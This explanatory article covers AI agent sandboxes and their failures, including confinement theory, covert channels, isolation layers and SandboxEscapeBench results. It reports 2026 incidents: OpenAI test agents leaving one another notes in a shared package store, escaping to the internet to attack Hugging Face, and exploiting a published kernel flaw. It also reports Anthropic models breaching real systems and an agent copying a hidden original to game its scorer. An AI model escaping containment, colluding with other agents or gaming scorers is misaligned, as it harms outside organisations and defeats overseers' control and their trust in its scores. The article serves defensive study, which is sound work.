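# Containing AI agents: how sandboxes work and why they fail

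## What it means to contain AI agents

Containing an AI agent means keeping the effects of its actions inside a boundary that its operators set. Researchers debated the idea for years before AI systems could do much that needed containing, usually by asking whether people could keep a very capable machine in a sealed "box" and still get any use out of it. Containment became a practical problem when companies let language models run programs, edit files and fetch web pages. A model that issues commands on a computer can affect anything that computer can reach, instead of affecting the world only through people who read its text.

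Companies that develop AI models train and test agents in sandboxes, restricted computing environments that limit what the code inside them can read, change and reach. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that a sandbox lets evaluators watch what a model does and measure its abilities while avoiding real-world harm.

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. Some of them reached the public internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and told the public on 21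 July.

The counts of agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation. Two members of METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI released in August.

METR has documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, though that count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions as well as those that escaped test environments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, OpenAI halted training again after agents escaped another sandbox despite upgrades made after the July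 breach, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

### Agents, runs and scorers

An agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The program, called the harness, sends the model a task, executes any command in the reply, and returns the output to the model as new text. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its limit on time or computation. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from launch to stop.

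*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) attributes many of the largest recent gains in reliability to components outside the model, namely memory that lasts between sessions, stored procedures and standard interfaces to tools. This complicates containment because what an agent can do depends partly on what it is connected to, so a safety finding about a model with one set of tools may not hold for the same model with another.

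Evaluators using *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, build a test from a dataset of tasks, an agent, its tools and a scorer, the program that checks whether a run has passed. In hacking tests, the agent usually proves success by obtaining a flag, a piece of arbitrary data that should be accessible only by breaking into the software that protects it.

Laboratories run large numbers of agents in both training and testing. They train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the laboratory adjusts it to make whatever earned a high score more likely. This requires many runs. Testing does too, because an agent may fail a task once and solve it the next time, so evaluators repeat each task. ExploitGym, the hacking test at the centre of the July breach, contains 898 tasks, so giving four models ten attempts at each would take 35,920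 runs. METR put the number of agents in the July experiments at "tens of thousands". When Anthropic checked its own past hacking tests for similar trouble, it went through more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). No human staff could follow that many runs as they happen. Many agents also run at the same time on the same infrastructure, even when their operators intend each to work alone.

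### Why tests run with some safeguards off

Models sold to the public have protections beyond their training. OpenAI's protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that encourage it to stay within bounds. In some products, a second model also reviews risky actions before they take effect.

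The ExploitGym agents ran without these protections. The classifiers were off because they block hacking, so a hacking test with them on would have measured the classifiers instead of the model's ability. OpenAI wanted to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities" because the strength of the underlying model determines how strong the safeguards must be before release. A low score from a model that had refused half the tasks would be falsely reassuring.

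That argument justifies switching off whatever lowers the score. It doesn't justify switching off a monitor that reads a run and raises an alarm, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score. Yet OpenAI's monitors of chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) did not run on these tests either. The system prompt is a harder case, because an instruction to stay in bounds might also discourage some legitimate attempts. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The effect is large, but OpenAI measured it itself, after the breach. Before leaving the prompt on, an evaluator would also want to know whether it lowers scores on the hacking tasks.

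Regardless of which safeguards should stay on, each one that is turned off increases reliance on the sandbox. In a product, a dangerous action has to get past the system prompt, the classifiers and perhaps a reviewer. In a test of dangerous abilities, the sandbox may be the only barrier between other people's computers and a capable agent assigned to break into software.

### The parts of a sandbox

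Many sandboxes start with a container, in which the operating system keeps a program and its files separate from the rest of the machine. Containers start quickly and use few resources because they share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that runs them (the host). But a flaw in that shared kernel can expose the host and every container on it. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host.

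Evaluators can run a container inside a virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can get out of containers, does this so that an agent that escapes is still inside the virtual machine, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026).

A sandbox needs separate rules for its network traffic. Operators may forbid egress, which is traffic that leaves the sandbox, allow it only to certain destinations, or leave it open. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container and varied the rules by task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could browse through a central cache.

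Few sandboxes are useful without any connections. Programmers usually install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public collections, rather than write everything from scratch. An agent that cannot do the same will fail at much ordinary work. A laboratory can provide an internal package store, which fetches packages from the public collections and passes them to the sandboxes. Such a store is a shared service, meaning a system outside the sandbox that many runs may use. An agent may need a credential to use it, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. OpenAI's store ran on Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog.

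### Three boundaries

A sandbox in a laboratory has at least three boundaries, and they can fail independently.

The outer boundary separates the agents from the outside world, including the internet and other organisations' systems. Most people think of this boundary when they hear that an AI has "escaped".

A boundary between agents keeps each run from reading or influencing the others. OpenAI intends this isolation in most of its training and testing, but it lets agents delegate work and communicate on a fraction of tasks. When runs that are supposed to be separate share findings, a score no longer measures what one agent can do, and agents may combine individually harmless discoveries to escape the sandbox.

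The boundary around the test machinery separates an agent from the systems that launch, record and score it. An agent that crosses it may pass the test without doing the task, or damage the record people would use to learn what happened. OpenAI found an agent passing this way in its training runs, where the task was to recreate a software library that the agent could query but not see. Without needing internet access, the agent used a flaw in the setup to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the original into its submission and earned the reward.

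There are other ways to classify isolation. The UK AI Security Institute classifies it by tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it may run code), host (whether the model can escape into the underlying machine) and network. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists five boundaries, which separate the agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the surrounding environment. The institute's classification suits someone building a single sandbox and doesn't cover other agents. The paper includes them, but mostly in systems designed for agents to communicate, where the danger is a malicious message that spreads. Neither scheme has a separate category for the scorer, which a laboratory needs because its scores feed back into training.

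The boundary between agents can fail while the outer boundary holds, as an invented example shows. An agent has to draw a chart from a table on a public website. It may install packages from the laboratory's internal store, but it may not browse. The network rule blocks its request for the website, and its container works as intended. But every run uses the same credential for the store, and that credential permits uploads as well as downloads. The agent uploads a small file and uses the filename to ask whether anyone has the table. Another agent, in another sandbox, finds the file while looking for a package and uploads the table, which was part of its own task. Nothing has gone out to the internet or come in from it, but the two agents have exchanged data through the store, and neither had to break anything to do so.

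The store could instead give each run a private area that no other agent can see, but fetch any address that a request names. The agents would then be separate from one another, but each could get the web page through the store. Or the store could restrict which addresses it fetches and keep the runs apart, while the scorer's reference chart sits in a folder that every run can read. An agent could then pass without drawing anything, even though the other two boundaries hold. An engineer who inspected only the container would find nothing wrong with it in any of these cases.

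### Four kinds of failure

Knowing which boundary failed leaves open how it failed, and the remedy depends on that.

An agent may break an isolation layer by exploiting a flaw in the container, the virtual machine or the kernel. On 9 July, two OpenAI agents, one after the other, gained full control within the virtual machine that enclosed their testing sandbox. The second then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. A broken layer needs to be repaired, and it needs another layer behind it. In this case the network controls were that other layer, and they worked for a time.

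An agent may instead misuse a connection that its operators permit. The network controls had stopped one agent, but it got around them through the package store, which had its own internet access. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of high-risk systems, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that an environment with a permitted connection to a package service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often use an air gap, a physical separation from the internet. Operators who need the connection have to limit what it can carry.

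Sometimes containment fails because the environment was never closed off. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Axios reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Preventing this required someone to check the settings, since a stronger sandbox would not have closed the connection.

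Agents inside a sandbox may also interact in ways that nobody planned. In May, OpenAI's agents started leaving one another notes in the package store. They used a credential they had all received, so they didn't need a software flaw. Someone auditing one run's permissions could easily miss this kind of failure, because it appears only when several runs use the same permission in the same place. Giving each run its own credentials and storage would address it.

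Real incidents mix these kinds. The route through OpenAI's package store relied on zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so it could fairly be called either a broken layer or a misused connection. Jing and colleagues classify work on agent safety by the boundary at which isolation is first lost. Under their rule, the OpenAI incident falls at the boundary between agents rather than at the store, because an agent left the first note to its peers on 12 May, about two weeks before agents first got onto the internet through a flaw in the store. The agents that got out relied in part on what they had read in the notes.

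## What theory says about perfect confinement

The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in the package store are a kind of leak that computer scientists described more than fifty years ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The program may do its job correctly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He thought leaks were harder to police than bad work because a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

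In a lab's sandbox, the agent is the untrusted program. It may leak a secret or send a command to someone else's computer. Both are flows of information, so the theory covers attacks as well as leaks.

### Lampson's three kinds of channel

A storage channel is anything that the confined program can alter and an outsider can inspect, immediately or later. The simplest example is a file. Lampson also described a channel that works even if the program has no permission to write anything, and credited it to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. It relies on the fact that some operating systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program opens a file for reading to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. Its accomplice then tries to open the same file for writing, and records a 1 if the system refuses or a 0 if it doesn't. The two programs synchronize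 using two more files, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to confirm receipt. AI agents have since used directory names as messages, which is also a storage channel.

A legitimate channel is an output the program is meant to produce. Lampson's example was the bill for the service. The program's owner gets a copy, and the program could encode data in the amount. Requiring bills to follow a fixed format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits but doesn't eliminate it. For an agent, the legitimate channel is the answer it submits.

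Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a channel that is not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get a message through if the first program has any effect on the second. Security researchers now usually use the term more broadly, for any path that carries information but wasn't designed for communication, which includes the file trick.

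Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would stop all of this. Lampson dismissed that rule as impractical, because even asking the operating system to open a file would break it. His second rule lets a confined program call others if each of them is either also confined or trusted not to leak. OpenAI's package store met neither condition, because it had its own internet access and exploitable flaws.

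The operating system can't be confined, so its designers have to make it trustworthy. Lampson argued that this was possible in principle. The designers would list every channel and block each one, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity to hide the real pattern. He conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he treated his six examples as a complete list only for the sake of argument.

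In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Each program would have to see a private clock that depended only on its own activity, and a user with a watch could still tell the real time.

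### What a slow channel can carry

Lampson's cheaper alternative was to accept a leak and limit its capacity, the number of bits it can carry per second. Low rates add up over a long run. A channel of 1 bit per second, left open for three days, carries

1 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 3 = 259,200 bits,

which is 32,400 bytes, or about 32 kilobytes. That is enough for more than 5,000 words of plain English text. A 256-bit encryption key would take 4 minutes and 16 seconds.

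Noise lowers these figures less than one might expect. If each bit has a probability p of arriving flipped, the capacity per transmitted bit is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When 11 per cent of the bits arrive wrong, the formula gives almost exactly one half, so the channel still carries about 16 kilobytes in the three days.

To keep an agent from leaking a full 256-bit key within three days, an operator would have to hold the channel below one bit every 17 minutes. That limit works against a single run, but if 256 runs know the key and each has its own channel, each can send a different bit and together they can leak the whole key in 17 minutes. A safe rate therefore depends on how many agents run at once and whether they can divide the key among themselves.

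### Noninterference

While Lampson described leaks by example, *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave a definition of noninterference that doesn't depend on a list of channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To put this in symbols, let w be any sequence of commands that users give to the system. Let view(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w, and let purge(w, G) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group H if, for every possible w and every user u in H,

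view(w, u) = view(purge(w, G), u).

Suppose that run A uploads a file to a shared store and run B then lists the store's contents. B sees a file, but if A's command is deleted from the sequence, B sees an empty folder. Because the two views differ, A interferes with B. Giving each run a private folder makes the listings identical. But if both folders are on one disk, A can fill it, and B's next upload will fail with an error that B would not otherwise have seen. This also counts as interference under the definition, even though an error message is not an obvious means of communication.

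Nobody can check every possible sequence one at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the task to single steps. It starts by grouping together all the states of the machine that look the same to B, and then requires three things:

- If two states look the same to B, then B's next command gets the same output in both.
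- If two states look the same to B, they still do after any one command, whoever gives it.
- A command from a user who must not interfere with B leaves B's view as it was.

If every command meets these conditions, a proof by induction extends the guarantee to sequences of any length.

Engineers have done this for a working system. *seL4*, a paper on the operating-system kernel of that name, reports a proof covering the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and boot code are correct. These are part of the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* adds that the kernel's original scheduler, which decides which program runs next, leaked information through its decisions, so the team had to prove its theorem for a modified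 version with fixed time slots.

The definition covers only what the model of the machine includes. If "what B sees" leaves out how long a reply took, a system can satisfy the equation while A signals to B by slowing B down. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that presented the seL4 result, stated on its slides that the proof does not cover timing channels. So the covert channels that Lipner thought too costly to close were still partly open after one of the most thorough proofs anyone had carried out on a real kernel.

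Complete separation is also more than most operators want. Rushby gives the example of an encryption device whose private side must be able to influence the public network, but never directly. Messages must go through an encryption unit, except for their address headers, which take a bypass. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to define this kind of policy was incorrect. Rushby argued that a later theorem by other researchers was also wrong, and he used a computer to check his own.

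### Whether a permission can leak

Most real systems control access with permissions, and an operator would like to know in advance whether a user or program could gain a permission it shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

Their model is a table in which each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command may check that certain rights are present, and may then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that lacked it.

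The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program by making it simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one square of the tape and owns the next, which puts the squares in order. A right that a subject holds over itself records the symbol on that square, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine corresponds to one command, and creating new subjects extends the tape. A particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can predict whether an arbitrary machine will reach that state, so none can predict whether the right will leak.

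Harrison and colleagues cautioned that the result rules out a single algorithm for all systems, but not proofs about individual ones. They gave a method for deciding the question in systems where each command makes only one change to the table, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file under Unix takes two changes, one to create it and one to record its owner. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but the computation may take too long to be practical. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook.

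In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li reported two errors in the 1976 paper's proofs, one of them in the analysis of how hard the single-change case is. That error does not affect the main result, but apparently no one had reported it before.

A laboratory can choose rules that make it easy to determine whether a right can leak. If each run receives a fixed set of rights at launch, and no command can transfer or create rights, none can leak. But these rules would not have prevented the notes in OpenAI's package store, because the agents shared a credential and could communicate without any right moving to a new holder.

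### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to AI. By a superintelligence they mean a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest people. Their argument has these premises:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
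2. R is general enough to simulate any Turing machine, and D can include any input to one.
3. R has at least one operation available that harms humans and takes a finite time.
4. To contain the machine is to stop it from acting when R running on D would harm humans, and to let it act otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always returns the right answer.
5. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

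For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then carries out the harmful operation. T runs in isolation and does no harm itself, so the new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. If Harm worked for every program, we could use it to find out whether T halts, which premise 5 rules out. Harm therefore cannot exist, and neither can containment as premise 4 defines it.

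The derivation is valid, so critics can only dispute its premises or what its conclusion covers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to know about a particular program, not every program. A program that prints one line and stops is entirely predictable, even though no method predicts all programs. CSER also disputed premise 2, arguing that designers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and could write it so that its behaviour is easier to verify.

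The first of these replies is strong. The second fits today's agents badly, because much of their purpose is to write and run new programs. But a proof about the sandbox doesn't need to predict what the agent will run. The seL4 theorem, for example, is about one fixed kernel and holds for any software running on it. Lampson also set out to confine an arbitrary program, and he accepted that some harmless programs would stop working under confinement. Premise 4, by contrast, requires a control that blocks every harmful action and permits every harmless one, and the impossibility theorem depends on both requirements. It therefore doesn't cover a sandbox that blocks some harmless actions, or one that keeps the harmful operation in premise 3 out of reach.

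Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions whose error rate can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", small Turing machines that run as long as possible, or write as many symbols as possible, before they halt. No algorithm can identify them at every size. When the paper appeared, the case of machines with five states was still open, with about 40 machines unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled it with a computer-checked proof that decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and establishes that the longest run before halting is 47,176,870 steps. A problem that is undecidable in general can therefore be solved in a particular case, but this one took a large collaboration, and the machines were far simpler than any AI system.

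### The reader as a channel

Even a sandbox proven perfectly secure has to let some output through to be useful. In the older debate about "boxing" an AI, the main worry was that the AI could manipulate the person reading that output.

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this in role-play, playing a boxed AI that tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper, over text, to release it. He reported that the first two volunteers gave in, but he did not publish the conversations. Two games with secret transcripts and nothing real at stake are weak evidence of how often people would yield, but they make it hard to claim that a determined gatekeeper is always enough. At least one agent has since put pressure on a real software maintainer.

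Later proposals tried to limit what the AI could communicate. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, analysed an "oracle", an AI that takes no actions and only answers questions. As Alfonseca and colleagues recount, Yudkowsky's games suggest that an oracle could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy proposed restricting the AI to yes-or-no answers and said that people should never let it out of the box.

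A yes or no is a single bit, but twenty of them can pick out one option from 1,048,576. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the danger. If engineers ask whether a design is safe to build and the machine answers yes, that one bit can lead to whatever damage the design does. Capacity limits work well against the theft of a key, whose length is known, but they don't limit how much a person will do in response to a short answer.

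Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels, having the customer determine what goes into them, fails at the same point. A customer can calculate a bill in advance from published prices, but someone who could calculate an agent's answer in advance wouldn't need the agent. Noninterference doesn't help either, since an agent whose work has no effect on what people see is useless. The closest formal match is Rushby's encryption device, with a human reviewer in place of the encryption unit, so that the agent can affect the outside world only through the reviewer. A proof could show that no other path exists, but Rushby noted that specifying what the components on the permitted path must do is a separate problem. Most of the difficulty lies in that second problem when a reviewer has to judge thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

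Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy examined the resulting trade-off between security and usefulness in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). The most secure box can make the AI useless, but how much usefulness an operator gives up depends on the task. A coding assistant is useful only if people run the code it writes. In a hacking test, the agent needs to output little more than a flag, which a scorer can reduce to pass or fail, so its output could be tightly restricted. Its inputs are harder to restrict because it still needs software packages.

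## How sandboxes isolate code, and where isolation fails

Most AI agents run on Linux, which is much larger than seL4 and less closely checked. Its source code has tens of millions of lines, though any one machine uses only part of it. Nobody can prove that much code free of flaws, so engineers limit how much of it an agent's programs can reach and add layers of isolation in case one fails.

To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Isolation layers differ mainly in which system calls they allow and which kernel handles them.

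### Restrictions on a single process

The lightest layer runs the agent's programs directly on the host and filters what they may do. For example, the kernel can refuse certain system calls or cap the memory a program uses. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) mentions such filters as a way to run students' code safely during automatic grading. They slow programs very little. But the program still shares the host's kernel with everything else on the machine, and often many files and network connections too. The trusted computing base is therefore the whole kernel plus the filter's rules, and a flaw in either can let the program escape.

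Many agents rely on a weaker defence, a denylist of forbidden commands that the harness checks before running anything. These lists are easy to get around because there are usually several ways to do the same thing on a computer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers confirmed these by running them in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An allowlist, which blocks every command it doesn't name, is safer, but the operator has to predict what the agent will need.

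Where the check runs also matters. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four assistants that people install on their own computers in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In all four, the code that enforced file permissions had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An operating system separates the code that enforces permissions from the programs it restricts, so that someone who takes over a program doesn't also gain control of the permissions.

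The main drawback of these restrictions is inconvenience. One paper in Rashidi's survey reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. It found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and approving its actions one by one. That choice makes it tempting to switch the protection off.

### Containers

A container gives a program its own file tree, list of running programs and network settings, so the program normally can't see the rest of the host. The kernel it shares with the host enforces this separation and handles its system calls in the usual way, so the program runs at close to full speed. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that much open-source agent software relies on Docker, a popular container system, while the largest cloud providers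 typically use stronger isolation.

The trusted computing base includes the host's kernel, the runtime that sets up each container and any software that assigns containers to machines. Operators can undo the isolation by granting administrator powers over the host to a container, or by connecting it to the interface that controls the other containers. Even a well-configured container depends on the runtime. Rashidi cites a flaw in runc, a widely used runtime, that let a specially crafted container reach the host's files until the developers fixed it in 2024. A flaw in the kernel can also expose the host's files.

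According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that a shared kernel is generally not a strong enough boundary on its own. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### User-space kernels and virtual machines

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host's kernel. The agent can't easily exploit a flaw in a part of the host's kernel that its requests never reach. To escape, it would usually need one flaw in the substitute and another in the narrow part of the host's kernel that the substitute uses. Both kernels are still in the trusted computing base, but the agent can reach much less of the host's. Each intercepted call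 takes longer, so work that opens many small files, such as building software, slows down considerably, while a long calculation hardly slows at all. Some programs don't run, because the substitute doesn't support every call.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several apparent ones. The virtual machines share the processor, memory chips, hypervisor and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A flaw in the hypervisor or the device code can let an agent escape. The shared processor can also leak information through timing, as in Lampson's covert channels.

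Micro virtual machines, such as those Amazon's Firecracker creates, leave out most of the devices that a full virtual machine imitates. They start in a fraction of a second and need little memory, so an operator can give one to every run. A full virtual machine starts more slowly and uses more memory, but it can run almost any operating system. It doesn't clearly isolate code better, though people often say it does. Both kinds rely on the same hardware features to separate guests, and every extra device adds code that may contain a flaw.

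AgentBay, a service run by Alibaba Cloud, gives each agent session its own virtual machine and private file storage, and destroys both when the session ends. Piao and colleagues describe network rules that block traffic between sessions and incoming traffic by default, but they don't mention a similar block on outgoing traffic. A virtual machine protects the host, but someone still has to decide what the machine may connect to.

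The two OpenAI agents that gained full control inside their virtual machine on 9 July had not broken through the hypervisor beneath it. But an agent with that much control can switch off any restriction enforced inside the machine, including a firewall, and use every connection the machine has. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the second agent at first.

A sandbox can also reveal information about its surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to find out what it could from inside a sandbox. The agent identified the institute from names in the network settings and security certificates. It also got an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings and identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. The agent learned all this without escaping, but such information could help an agent plan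 an escape.

### Separate hardware without a network

The strongest layer is a computer that shares no hardware with other systems and has no network connection. An agent that takes over its kernel gains control of only that computer. The operator no longer has to trust a hypervisor or firewall, but does have to trust the machine, the people with access to it and whatever they use to carry files in and out, because an infected file or a careless person can break the isolation.

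Having no network connection is also inconvenient, because someone has to copy every software package across by hand, and an agent can't wait for that each time it needs one. Large models need many specialised processors and usually run outside the sandbox, which only executes their commands. To remove every connection, an operator has to put the model's computers inside the boundary as well. Otherwise a link has to remain for commands and their results, and the software at the other end becomes part of the trusted computing base.

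Operators can't yet use published figures to weigh each layer's security against its performance overhead. Rashidi reports that one design, which isolates an agent's third-party apps from one another, added less than 30 per cent overhead on most tested queries. Another design can save or restore a sandbox's state in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark.

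### How often models get out of containers

Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well agents break isolation. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness planted in the container's configuration, the runtime, the kernel or the software that manages containers. The agent had a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there. The researchers told it to get out and read a flag in the surrounding virtual machine, but not which weakness to look for.

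An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional, where 1 meant under ten minutes and 5 meant about two hours. Each model attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per attempt. The researchers later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per run | Runs that escaped |
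|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

The last four percentages follow from the number of failures Marchand and colleagues give for each model, assuming that all 90 runs took place.

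In the first round, the best models usually solved the easy tasks, which resemble real configuration mistakes by developers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of runs at level 3, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once. The newer model's advantage is somewhat smaller than these results suggest, because its token limit was 40 times higher and success generally rises with the number of tokens.

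In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent's exploit damaged the sandbox, which then stopped responding. The researchers counted these crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. That rule is sensible for judging risk, but it means the 84 per cent success rate probably understates what the model can do.

GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92 per cent of its failed runs, and it often raised questions about authorisation. Some of the gap may therefore reflect reluctance rather than inability, and an operator shouldn't treat failures of that kind as evidence that the sandbox is secure.

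Many runs in the first round cost only about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. If each run has a probability p of escaping and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs escapes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 1 per cent chance of escape, 300 independent runs have a 95 per cent chance of at least one escape. The true figure may be lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, or higher if the copies can share what they find.

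These rates don't measure how likely a real sandbox is to fail, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, told the agents to escape and had nobody watching for intrusions. They also left hypervisor flaws out of scope, so the results don't show how often models can break out of a virtual machine.

An accident during development may be better evidence about real sandboxes. Models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two used default login credentials left in the virtual-machine layer, and the other two used kernel flaws different from the ones the tasks were meant to test. The researchers were specialists building a test of isolation, yet they missed these gaps until the models found them.

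### Known flaws and slow patching

The researchers also told two models which weakness was present. This roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. So for some models, much of the difficulty is finding the flaw. A public security notice identifies the flaw for them, and often someone publishes a working exploit as well.

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took advantage of this. They noticed that their host machine ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it to the machine and used it to escape from a container belonging to the package store. This gave them full control of the host, from which they moved to other connected systems. The break-in played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems set off the alert that led the company to discover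 that attack.

Unlike a zero-day, a published flaw usually has a fix. Operators often delay installing it because a new kernel generally means restarting the machine and interrupting whatever is running. On an ordinary internal server, a short delay may be reasonable, since an attacker would first have to get into the network and find the server. The same delay is unsafe for a sandbox, because the agent already runs code there. Each run can check the kernel's version and look for a matching flaw. If a laboratory starts 1,000 runs a day on affected machines and takes a week to patch them, 7,000 runs will have had the chance to do this.

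Cutting off the internet would have made the public exploit harder to get, but it doesn't solve the problem, because models remember many older flaws from their training data. In one of the unintended escapes from SandboxEscapeBench, the model recalled that a publicly known default key existed and where to find it. A model won't remember a flaw published after its training, but a capable one may discover it by studying the system. This makes it more important to patch flaws promptly, though patching is also less likely to be enough.

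Giving each run its own kernel limits the damage from the remaining flaws. After the July incident, OpenAI required micro virtual machines for all work in that research environment.

### The escape of Claude Mythos Preview

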